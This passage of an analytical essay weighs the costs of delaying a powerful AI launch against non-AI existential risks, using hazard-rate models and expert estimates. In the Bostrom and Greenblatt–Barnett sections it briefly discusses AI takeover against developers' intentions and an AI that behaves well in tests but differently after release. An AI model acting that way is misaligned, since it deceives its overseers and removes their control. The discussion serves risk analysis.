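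| Nuclear war, Ord | One scholar's judgement | 1 in 1,000 a century | 0.010% |
| All non-AI risks, XPT experts | Medians, total minus AI | About 3% by 2100 | 0.39% |
| All non-AI risks, XPT superforecasters | Medians, total minus AI | About 0.6% by 2100 | 0.08% |
| Named non-AI risks, XPT experts | Sum of medians | 1.6% by 2100 | 0.20% |
| Named non-AI risks, XPT superforecasters | Sum of medians | 0.09% by 2100 | 0.012% |
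| *Catastrophes that civilisation would probably survive* | | | |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity, XPT | Medians, experts and superforecasters | 8% and 4% by 2100 | 1.1% and 0.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million, Williams and colleagues | Medians, experts and superforecasters | 5% and 1% by 2045 | 2.5% and 0.5% |
| Human-caused epidemic kills 100,000, Forecasting Research Institute | Median of experts | 0.3% a year | 3.0% |
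| Similar outbreak, Parry and colleagues | Median of experts and superforecasters | 0.2% a year | 2.0% |

The lower half of the table also matters for h. Civilisation might never recover from a war that killed a tenth of humanity, which would make the war an existential catastrophe. If the chance of never recovering were one in ten, which is an assumption rather than anyone's estimate, this would add about 0.1 points per decade to the experts' figures and 0.05 to the superforecasters', making the superforecasters' named total five times as large. A war that humanity survives could also make the eventual AI launch more dangerous. McAleese warns that a breakdown in international relations might intensify technological competition and make safety agreements harder to reach.

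### A stall that lasts for centuries

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries about stagnation lasting much longer than any AI pause now under discussion. He argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more researchers, while low birth rates will eventually shrink the population that supplies them. Progress could then stall, which would be dangerous if many people could already engineer pathogens and nobody had yet invented good defences. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is and will be safe only at the top.

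Such a stall might end when some society returned to fast growth or when AI took over research, but it could last a very long time. MacAskill points out that even if it had a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be more than a thousand years.

Using the expected length of a stall overstates the risk, though. At Ord's rate, a stall of 1,180 years (the weighted average of those two cases) would carry a 66% chance of existential catastrophe. Calculating the risk for each case separately gives 17% for two centuries and near-certainty for ten thousand years, for a weighted average of 25%. This is lower because the long case supplies most of the expected years, but its risk can't exceed 100%. At the superforecasters' rate for named risks, the weighted average is about 1.3%.

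A 25% risk is still enormous, and MacAskill's case for avoiding a stall of that kind is strong if Ord's estimate is even roughly right. But the case applies little to a short pause, since five years carries a risk of about 0.5% at Ord's rate and about 0.006% at the superforecasters' rate for named risks.

### Why the rate moves

There are good reasons to expect h to change even if invention stopped tomorrow, though treating it as constant is convenient. One reason is that knowledge spreads after its discovery. Most tournament teams thought technology would make pathogens easier to synthesise or alter, and several forecasters considered attack easier than defence. Williams reports that the median forecast for the number of countries suspected of running bioweapons programmes by 2050 was 7 among superforecasters and 10.5 among experts. New kinds of danger may also emerge. In 2024, a group of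 leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms with a reversed molecular structure that might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

Political events can change the rate faster than technology does. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues saw a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median estimate was that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. Fear of war has also grown. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) describes a United Nations survey of 1,300 people in government, business and civil society, in which 76% expected large-scale war within seven years. That figure measures anxiety, and the respondents were not predicting extinction. They also ranked biological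 risks as less imminent than respondents to the 2024 survey had.

A shrinking population would affect existential risk more slowly. It would leave fewer people to invent vaccines, as MacAskill fears, but also fewer who might misuse a laboratory, and neither effect could be large within ten years.

Other changes reduce the risk. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. Medicine has improved so much that forecasters discount the historical record of natural plagues. The historical estimates that teams most often used put the chance that a natural pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 20–24%. The tournament's medians were about 4% for superforecasters and 8% for biologists. Governments could also do more. In the nuclear survey, the median expert thought that six policies, including a secure crisis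 line between all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk. The median expert gave the crisis line only a 15% chance of being set up.

The tournament also asked for forecasts for three dates, which show whether people expect the hazard to rise. For nuclear extinction, the superforecasters gave 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, so the implied yearly rate after 2050 is about ten times the rate before 2030. The nuclear experts' forecasts imply that the rate rises by a factor of about 3.5. If these forecasts are right, century-long averages overstate the risk from a delay in the next few years. But both groups' forecasts of nuclear *catastrophe* imply a nearly flat rate. For the extinction forecasts to be right as well, nuclear wars would have to become far deadlier without becoming more frequent. That is possible, but the rising extinction rate looks more like another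 sign of how badly people handle tiny probabilities.

### What a delay holds fixed

The right h depends on what happens instead of the launch. In strict stagnation, all technology stops advancing, so no new technological dangers appear. This removes most of Ord's allowance for unforeseen and other human-made dangers, lowering his figure from 0.91% to about 0.37% per decade. Even that may be too high, because his pandemic estimate covers a century in which biotechnology would normally keep advancing.

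A pause on stronger AI leaves all other research running, so for that case the full 0.91% is the right reading of Ord.

Existing AI models would also keep producing science during a pause. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. If AI were frozen at that level, research would still be much faster than in 2020. Mathematics is an easy case because proofs don't require laboratory work or clinical trials, as vaccines do, and a fixed set of models would presumably run short of problems it could solve. Still, some of the benefits people expect from a launch would arrive during the pause, so we would lose less from a pause than from stagnation.

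The definition of h also includes the dangers those same models bring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only lone attackers and gets a similar increase, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, if AI helps many more science graduates to synthesise viruses and plan attacks.

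A laboratory trial then gave some reassurance. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in building a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. After they saw this result, the median in the survey by Parry and colleagues fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Models that did well on a written test had evidently not helped novices much in the lab. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. The same forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

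No one knows how much of this increase applies to the existential part of h. If extinction risk from engineered pathogens rose fivefold along with the epidemic risk, the biologists' figure would rise from 0.13% to about 0.65% per decade, more than all the non-AI risk that the XPT experts' medians imply. The superforecasters' figure would rise from 0.0013% to 0.0065% and still hardly matter.

Safeguards can also reduce risk without the launch of a more powerful AI system. Experts estimated that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed safeguards against the manipulation of AI models and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Governments could impose both measures during a pause, so an analyst should attribute to the delay only the risk that would remain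 with such measures in place.

### How much of the rate AI could remove

Engineered pandemics are the risk that very capable AI is most likely to reduce, because detection, vaccine design and drug discovery are technical problems on which it could plausibly make fast progress. Nuclear war is harder to address because it depends on what governments decide. AI might help them verify treaties, but it might also speed up military escalation or threaten one side with sudden inferiority. Natural risk is too small for its removal to matter. Powerful AI would help people manage unforeseen technologies but would also bring them sooner, so its net effect on that risk is unclear.

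If a successful launch removed all of Ord's pandemic risk and half of the rest, it would remove about 0.6 of his 0.91 percentage points per decade, so f, the removable share of the state risk, would be about 0.7. Under strict stagnation, the baseline excludes most of the unforeseen dangers, so removing them doesn't count as a benefit of AI.

A defensible range for total h is about 0.01% to 1% per decade, or 0.001% to 0.1% a year. The lower end accepts the superforecasters' estimates for named causes and assumes that survivors always recover. The upper end is roughly Ord's view, though widespread AI help with pathogens could push the rate above it.

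For someone unsure where in this range the truth lies, the right figure is the average, not the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, because the chance of survival lost to one more year of stagnation is proportional to h. Averaging Ord's 0.91% and the superforecasters' 0.012% gives 0.46% per decade, whereas the logarithmic midpoint is only 0.1%. Averaging Ord's figure with the two broader XPT figures, 0.39% and 0.08%, also gives 0.46%, about half the rate in the worked case. With a launch risk of 10%, stagnation risk during the first year of waiting would then lower the chance of survival by about 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.09, and by even less if AI could remove only part of the hazard.

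## Whether faster technological progress lowers total risk

Technology can raise or lower the hazard rate. Scientists made nuclear war and engineered pandemics possible, but they also invented vaccines. So far, the dangers have grown faster than the defences. Even so, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing progress is usually a mistake for anyone worried about survival, because it means spending more years at each risky level of technology.

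### The area under the hazard curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the graph of the hazard rate across all future years the hazard curve. The area under the curve is the total risk, X. X is in the same units as Gan's cumulative hazard, so the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

If the hazard curve levels off above zero, the area under it is infinite, which is why permanent stagnation is eventually fatal. The area is also infinite if the hazard falls steadily but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years from now. Long-term survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

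In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the risk level by level instead of year by year gives

X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA,

where h(A) is the hazard rate at level A and s(A) is the speed of progress when the world reaches it. Speed is in the denominator because a world that moves through a level twice as fast spends half as long there and takes on half the risk.

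Suppose the world needs 50 years of progress at a hazard of 0.1% a year, then another 50 at 0.3%, to reach safety. These annual hazards add up to 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of survival. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years at the same annual hazards, so the total falls to 0.1 and the chance of survival rises to 90%. People in the faster world would see the hazard triple after 25 years instead of 50, and they might well blame the speed, even though it raised their chance of survival.

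If the curve never falls far enough for the area under it to be finite, long-run survival is impossible, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. A permanent increase in speed might make survival possible by making the area finite.

The gain in progress also has to last to lower total risk. If technology runs a year ahead for a while and then returns to its old schedule, the world spends that time at the hazard rate it would otherwise have faced a year later, which adds risk while the rate is rising. By the same reasoning, a pause before the hazard rate peaks would slightly reduce this kind of risk if the world later made up the lost progress in full.

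### What a ten-year leap is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the argument with a simulation that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. In the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, and for now the hazard grows with it. The simulated chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

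Now let technology jump ten years ahead overnight, an increase of 22%. The world skips a slice of the hazard curve that starts at 0.1% and rises by 2% a year, with an area of

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011.

Removing that slice multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. This raises the chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points for each year gained.

This gain is nearly the same as the cost of waiting in the break-even rule. Multiplying the 0.1% hazard by the 65% chance of surviving everything else gives 0.065 percentage points, and the rest of the gain comes from the rise in the hazard over the decade. If the whole hazard curve were a tenth as high, which is consistent with estimates of non-AI risk, the gain would be about 0.01 points a year.

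Safety research might reduce risk by much more than even the higher figure. In the worked case for the break-even rule, a year of research cut the risk of a failed launch by one percentage point, about fourteen times as much. If slowing all technology by a year produced that improvement, it would be worth doing. The simple model leaves out this possibility because the risk at a given level of technology never falls over time in it.

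### Why wealth might bring the risk down

The simple model doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that relying on it alone would mean speeding up in the "blind hope" of a safer future. They therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying for systems that detect pandemics.

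The hazard is now proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the most that society could consume with its technology and x is the share of A that it does consume. Because α is above zero, new technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. By assumption, β is also larger than α, so a society can always reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all its new capacity into safety.

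A poor society has good reasons not to give up consumption for safety. Extra consumption is worth a great deal to its members, and the future they would be protecting is not yet very comfortable. As they get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually they start to make that trade. The hazard therefore rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and have found or predicted something similar for pollution.

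Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer, which is represented in the model by the parameter γ. The simulation sets γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. If life is only just worth living at a consumption level of 1, then raising consumption from 1 to 4 adds one unit of welfare per year, going from 4 to 16 adds half a unit, and going from 16 to 64 adds a quarter. The total can never exceed two units, so very rich people would gain little from consuming more compared with what they would lose by dying. In this model, survival is possible only if γ is above 1.

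With these numbers, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2% a year. It then declines slowly, eventually by about 0.4% a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. The dangerous period therefore lasts a few centuries, and about nine-tenths of the remaining total risk comes after the peak.

Faster growth now also helps because it brings forward the wealth that pays for safety, and because the prospect of a richer future gives people more reason to protect themselves today. At the simulation's values, catastrophe is certain in the long run even if technology grows forever in proportion to the fourth power of time, because people never get rich quickly enough.

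Some evidence supports the wealth effect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that economic models in which richer societies prioritize safety over growth more strongly seem to fit the data. The timing in the simulation is less convincing, because its planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and attribute it to the particular hazard function. A modified function lets safety spending grow while the hazard is still rising, which looks more like the past century.

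### When the discovery itself is the danger

The model so far covers only state risk. Transition risk might come from a virology experiment or, in an example Trammell and Aschenbrenner used in a 2025 talk, from building an AI whose effects are unknown and immediate. They include transition risk by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta).

Doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level of technology. If policy stays the same, the total risk therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

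| Exponent on speed, ζ | Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |
| 2 | Quadrupled | Doubled |

An exponent of one means that an experiment's risk doesn't depend on how many others are running. The economist Charles Jones used this assumption in a 2016 model that likens research to Russian roulette, and again in a 2024 model of AI. Gan makes the same assumption about the step to a stronger AI model. The exponent would be above one if technologies were more dangerous when they arrived together, perhaps because regulators had less time to study each. It would be below one if one set of precautions could cover several experiments at once.

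Under the roulette assumption, cancelling an experiment lowers total risk, but postponing it does not. Suppose ten dangerous technologies lie ahead, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation when someone first builds it. The chance of surviving all ten is 90.4%, whether they arrive a year apart or a decade apart. A world that stopped for good after the third would have a 97.0% chance of surviving its experiments, but it would keep whatever state risk it already had. If completing all ten would have ended a state risk of 0.1% a year, about seventy years of exposure to that risk would offset the gain from stopping.

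Most real cases presumably mix state risk and transition risk, so there can be a safest speed. Suppose that at today's pace the state risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk is 0.4% a year, and that the annual transition risk rises with the square of speed. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. At half speed, the same progress takes two years and adds 0.4 points, 0.2 of each kind. At a quarter of the speed, it takes four years and adds 0.5 points again, because the state risk has longer to build up. Half speed is therefore the safest, and halting progress before reaching safety would be the worst choice in the long run because the state risk would keep accumulating.

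In December 2025 Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a revised version centred on this safest speed. According to its abstract, the speed is typically positive and possibly high, and below it raising consumption does not conflict with reducing risk. According to a passage in *Strategy*, a commentary from the business newsletter 2PM, the safest speed may be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This claim is more cautious than "faster is safer", because the world may already be moving faster than the safest speed.

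In the model, good policy widens the range of exponents for which a brief acceleration lowers total risk. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, the exponent only has to be below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 at the simulation's values. Until then the threshold is one, and in the simulation the planner does not begin for another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula makes acceleration look safer than it is, because it assumes that one safety effort protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own.

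### Whether the time of perils ends

The argument that faster progress lowers total risk depends on a safer period lying ahead. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", a dangerous period between inventing the means of self-destruction and learning to control them. Derek Parfit and Ord took up the idea. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is good reason to believe it. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. The same reasoning seems to imply that the danger will grow.

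He also shows that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the perils last. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life when the perils last two centuries. When they last twenty, it is worth less than half a century, because humanity will almost certainly go extinct later anyway. The simulation's 65% chance of survival is close to the 64% chance of getting through two centuries at 20% risk each, which puts the simulation near the optimistic end of his range.

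Thorstad finds that the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. He takes the Kuznets-curve argument more seriously and calls it one of the best available, but his objections are to a 2020 draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Aschenbrenner had already acknowledged in its abstract that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly runs into diminishing returns. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, which reviewed the draft with input from Trammell, found several common objections weak and others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of it.

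Thorstad objects that the draft made consumption the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. The 2024 model largely resolves this, because technology raises the hazard directly. He also objects that safety work can itself be dangerous, and that objection still applies to the 2024 model. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model assumes a society can always buy more safety by giving up enough consumption. If some dangers have no safe remedy, however much a society spends, β may not be larger than α, and wealth alone won't bring the hazard down.

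If Thorstad is right and the hazard never falls far enough for humanity to survive indefinitely, faster progress can still shorten the time humanity has. A world that stagnates at a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent hazard of 0.1% would last about 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can happen in their model when γ is below 1.

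Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. This is the most important possibility for the timing of an AI launch. The basic break-even rule assumes that a successful launch ends the perils.

### Bringing the end forward

Ord doubts the value of speeding up for a different reason. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines science, the economy, institutions and moral attitudes all permanently moving ahead by one year. This would make every later date a little better, but humanity will end one day, and the value of the advance depends on whether it also brings that end forward.

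Suppose life today has a quality of 1 and life in humanity's last years will have a quality of 10. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at quality 1 with one at quality 10, a gain of 9. If the end comes from something that progress leads to, such as an invention that always destroys its inventors, it arrives a year earlier. Humanity still passes through all the same stages except the year it skipped, so it loses 1. With these numbers, advancing progress breaks even if there is a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. Ord considers this kind of reasoning a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but he doesn't claim to know which kind of ending is more likely.

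This is fairly easy to reconcile with the hazard curve. Under the roulette assumption, faster progress doesn't change the chance of catastrophe but makes any catastrophe happen sooner, which is the loss Ord describes. Under pure state risk, the skipped year would have carried some risk, so skipping it makes humanity more likely to reach every later stage. Ord counts nuclear war among the endings that progress would bring forward, but it fits only partly, because the weapons already exist and each year with them adds risk. Getting past those years sooner would help if the danger later declined.

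How much a lost year matters compared with a change in risk depends on how much is at stake. On the impersonal view, if a percentage point of survival is worth ten million years, then 0.07 points are worth about 700,000 years, and one lost year is trivial by comparison. If humanity's prospects are much shorter, as Thorstad fears, the lost year matters more.

Ord also argues that if advancing everything together would be harmful, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing the whole. He suspects that the remaining parts might include much of technology and economic growth, which would be awkward for people who support progress in general.

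### Bad policy and AI on its own

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological progress raises total risk. The hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress is harmful in this example because it brings the dangers sooner but not the protection, which improves only with time.

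The case for faster progress depends heavily on whether safety improves as quickly as technology and wealth do. That case is weaker the more safety depends on elapsed time. International agreements and public institutions probably need years to develop, however rich the world is, and some alignment research may too.

The wealth argument also assumes a planner who balances consumption against safety correctly. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that real governments fall far short of this, even if they care little about distant generations. They estimate that spending $400 billion well over ten years would cut the decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would take about 0.06% of the world's consumption and reduce the risk by more than 5% in relative terms. Ord put actual spending aimed specifically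 at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020, which is 1/400 of Shulman and Thornley's yearly figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Ord's figure omits the cost of safety rules and much work that also reduces smaller dangers, but those omissions would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Shulman raised a deeper problem in 2019, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. States may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that fear doesn't disappear as their citizens grow richer. If rivalry is the main reason for underspending on safety, growth will reduce risk less than the Kuznets curve suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slower progress would be safer only if this underspending were severe and lasting. That seems right for state risk, but after eight decades of nuclear deterrence, severe and lasting underspending is easy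 to imagine.

Their results also apply only to faster progress across all technologies. They say that subsidising a risky technology ahead of the defences against it need not lower total risk, and that holding back the tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may well do more for safety than any change in overall speed. The paper doesn't argue against regulation either, since one of the main benefits of getting rich sooner in the model is that strict regulation arrives sooner.

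The 2025 talk gives three conditions under which someone who cares only about survival should still want faster AI development. First, AI must speed up technology of every kind, so that delaying AI delays all of it. Second, the danger must come mainly from the state of technology, or else rise not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress. Third, policymakers must trade off consumption and safety well. The first condition becomes more plausible as AI takes over more research, but an AI that can do both vaccine and weapons research would hasten the dangers along with the defences. The talk explicitly leaves open the merits of targeted slowdowns, in which AI alone is slowed while other research continues.

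## How much alignment risk a year of delay removes

Whether slowing AI alone is worthwhile depends mostly on how fast the failure probability, R, falls during the delay. The worked examples assumed a fall of 10% a year because that is a round number. Published guesses run from almost nothing to more than seven percentage points a year, and one scenario implies far more. Forecasters can at least check the hazard rate against the long record of human survival and eight decades with nuclear weapons. They have no such record for safety research on very powerful AI, and nobody has measured how fast that research reduces the risk.

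### Calendar time and safety work

A delay makes the launch safer only through the extra safety work done before it. If a laboratory stops training new models and moves its safety researchers to product work, the delay adds a year of exposure to the risks of stagnation and removes little alignment risk.

In Gan's scenario, an AI company normally gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Half of its safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff learn from models already in use. A pause that gives all the computing power to customers therefore cuts safety learning to half its usual speed. If the company instead moves the 50% used for capabilities into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, which is more than four times as fast as when customers get all the computing power. Returns diminish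 quickly, so giving safety research all the computing power, twenty times its usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast as usual. These ratios are rough assumptions, but estimating the yearly fall in R requires similar ones.

A year of safety work may also remove more risk at some times than at others. Gan cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years earlier. If he is right, a year of delay now removes more risk than it would have then, and a year of delay later might remove even more.

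Some things can be learned only from stronger systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from letting time pass at a fixed scale. Learning by doing is risky because increases in scale are irreversible in the paper's model, while learning by waiting postpones the technology's benefits. Sometimes both are necessary, because a side effect of a large deployment may appear only after it has run for long enough, and a long wait with weak systems would not reveal it.

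Their main model covers finding out whether a technology is dangerous, not making it safer. They also sketch a version with safety work, which assumes that harms become no easier to fix, and possibly harder, as the technology scales up, while Bostrom assumes nearly the opposite.

### Bostrom's phases of safety progress

Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases, with the second starting when very powerful AI is first ready to deploy. In Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop methods that seem likely to carry over to stronger ones. They don't yet know the final design, so he expects moderate progress.

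Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building the system and deploying it widely. Researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions, alter it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks to months (Phase 2a), followed by about a year of fast progress (2b). Because researchers solve the easiest problems first, he expects progress to drop back to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years (2c) and finally become very slow (2d).

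The mathematics is a small extension of the exponential model. If researchers spend a time t in each phase and make progress there at a continuous rate r, then

R = R0 × e^(−(r₁t₁ + r₂ₐt₂ₐ + r₂ᵦt₂ᵦ + …)).

The table applies this to a system that carries a 20% risk when it first exists. The lengths are in line with Bostrom's descriptions, but the rates are only illustrative.

| Phase | Length | Rate of safety progress | Risk at the end | Points removed, per year |
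|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 80% a year | 13.4% | 26.5 |
| 2b | 1 year | 50% a year | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| 2c | 3 years | 10% a year | 4.9% | 0.6 |
| 2d | First year | 1% a year | 4.8% | 0.05 |

The first twelve months of this pause remove 12 points of risk. A year's delay during Phase 1, when risk falls by 10% a year, would have lowered the 20% risk by only 2 points. If the developer is going to pause in Phase 2 anyway, the Phase 1 delay lowers the final risk by a tenth, from 6.7% to 6.0%, or only 0.7 points. That is why, when Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose the length of both phases, the best plan in several scenarios is to hurry through Phase 1 and then pause.

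The phases explain why the pause should come late, but how long it should last depends on how much harm each year of waiting does. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the pause in the table would be worth continuing to the end of Phase 2c, a total of four years and three months. Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths among people alive today, about 2.5% a year. Under his basic formula, including those deaths would end the pause after Phase 2b, at 15 months. His own scenarios often give a best pause of months or a few years.

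Bostrom's argument rests on a plausible account of how research progresses, but he gives no measurements of progress in any phase. Engineers do usually learn more from a finished machine than from its predecessors. But a very powerful AI might behave well in tests and differently after release. Access to the real system would then help much less than Bostrom expects.

### Greenblatt and Barnett on a short pause

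Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, disagreed about this in the comments on KatjaGrace's post *Winning the power to lose* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of AI takeover by about a half, or maybe a third. By takeover he means an AI seizing a large share of power against its developers' intentions. He puts the chance of that at about 30% if transformative AI arrives. On these estimates, the pause would remove 10 to 15 percentage points of risk, or 5 to 7.5 points a year. Proportionally, R would fall by 18% to 29% a year.

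These figures apply only to a pause that begins around the time AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety, and that holds back only general capability. Companies could keep deploying their existing models and making them cheaper. Greenblatt would call for this pause only if AI would otherwise go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than about two and a half years, and only if nobody had robustly solved alignment by then. Using 7.5 points as the value of a year's delay at any other time would be a mistake.

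His reasoning starts from how little safety work would happen without a pause. Developers might have only a few months between automating AI research and having to hand safety work over to the AIs, and might spend perhaps 7% of their effort on alignment in that time. A two-year pause with 70% of effort on alignment would give ten times as long at ten times the intensity. If this hundredfold increase only halves the risk, each doubling of the work removes about 10% of it. So Greenblatt's estimate doesn't require research to be very productive. (The calculation ignores everything researchers learned beforehand. Counting that would make the proportional increase in work smaller, so each doubling would have to achieve more.)

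Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%, and he is very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully change it. He argues that safety research depends on a feedback loop between developing a technology and using it in the real world, which a pause would interrupt. As far as he can tell, the theoretical alignment research associated with LessWrong has done almost nothing to make existing systems safe. He thinks even long, well-timed delays would reduce existential risk by a tiny amount at most.

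Barnett doesn't estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk, so a figure has to be assumed. A pause could remove at most the whole 4 percentage points. If it removed a twentieth of the risk, the gain would be 0.2 points. Dividing 4% by 30 years gives 0.13% a year, but this is the average rate at which he expects the danger to arrive, not the amount a year of delay would remove. If nobody learned anything during a one-year delay, the chance of extinction by a fixed date would still fall, because the AI would have had one year less in which to cause it, but R would not change.

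Greenblatt and Barnett are closer on the level of risk than their headline numbers suggest. Greenblatt thinks only about a quarter of takeovers would end in literal extinction, so he puts the chance of AI causing extinction over the same 30 years at about 6%. His two-year pause therefore removes roughly 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points of extinction risk a year, given that transformative AI arrives. They disagree much more about how quickly R would fall. They also differ on values. Barnett does not particularly favour humans over AIs when he thinks about distant generations, so a takeover that left people alive would be less of a loss to him than the impersonal standard used so far implies.

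Greenblatt has a good answer to the argument about feedback. In his pause, companies keep deploying models, so the feedback continues. Very fast progress would itself cut off feedback, because people would have no time to learn from one generation of AI before the next replaced it. He also points out that if early research carries over poorly to powerful systems, a larger share of the useful work must happen once those systems are available, which makes extra time at that stage more valuable. But he concedes that a poor record in one branch of safety research could equally be a reason to expect less from the rest. Nobody has yet tried the kind of work he has in mind at the scale he describes.

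A third commenter, Random Developer, calls alignment a fairy tale and expects humans to lose control more than 90% of the time once superintelligence exists. On that view, R is very high and hardly falls however long people work on alignment, so a delay would gain little.

### A month-by-month model of pausing

Gan starts from judgements similar to Greenblatt's, which covered his pause as a whole, and works out what they imply for each month. Gan uses the 18-month scenario described earlier, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) at 75%.

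At any moment, the danger is the state hazard of the current model plus the step hazard of moving to a stronger one, both multiplied by e^(−S). S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the danger from every later model. To find out how fast S grows, Gan uses another of the group's judgements, which is that outside risk assessments and government caps would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and computing power standing still. The monthly rate of learning, σ, then has to satisfy

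0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The first term is the hazard of keeping the initial model in use during the pause. The second is what remains of the original cumulative hazard of 1.386 after a year of learning. The right side, 0.511, is the cumulative hazard for a 40% risk. The solution is about 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Over the year, research cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause adds 0.018.

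The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore an assumption, and the 8.3% restates it in different units. The model is useful for finding what else would have to be true. If the company used the pause to move the computing power it spends on capabilities into safety research, then followed its original development path a year late, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 60 percentage points, to 15%.

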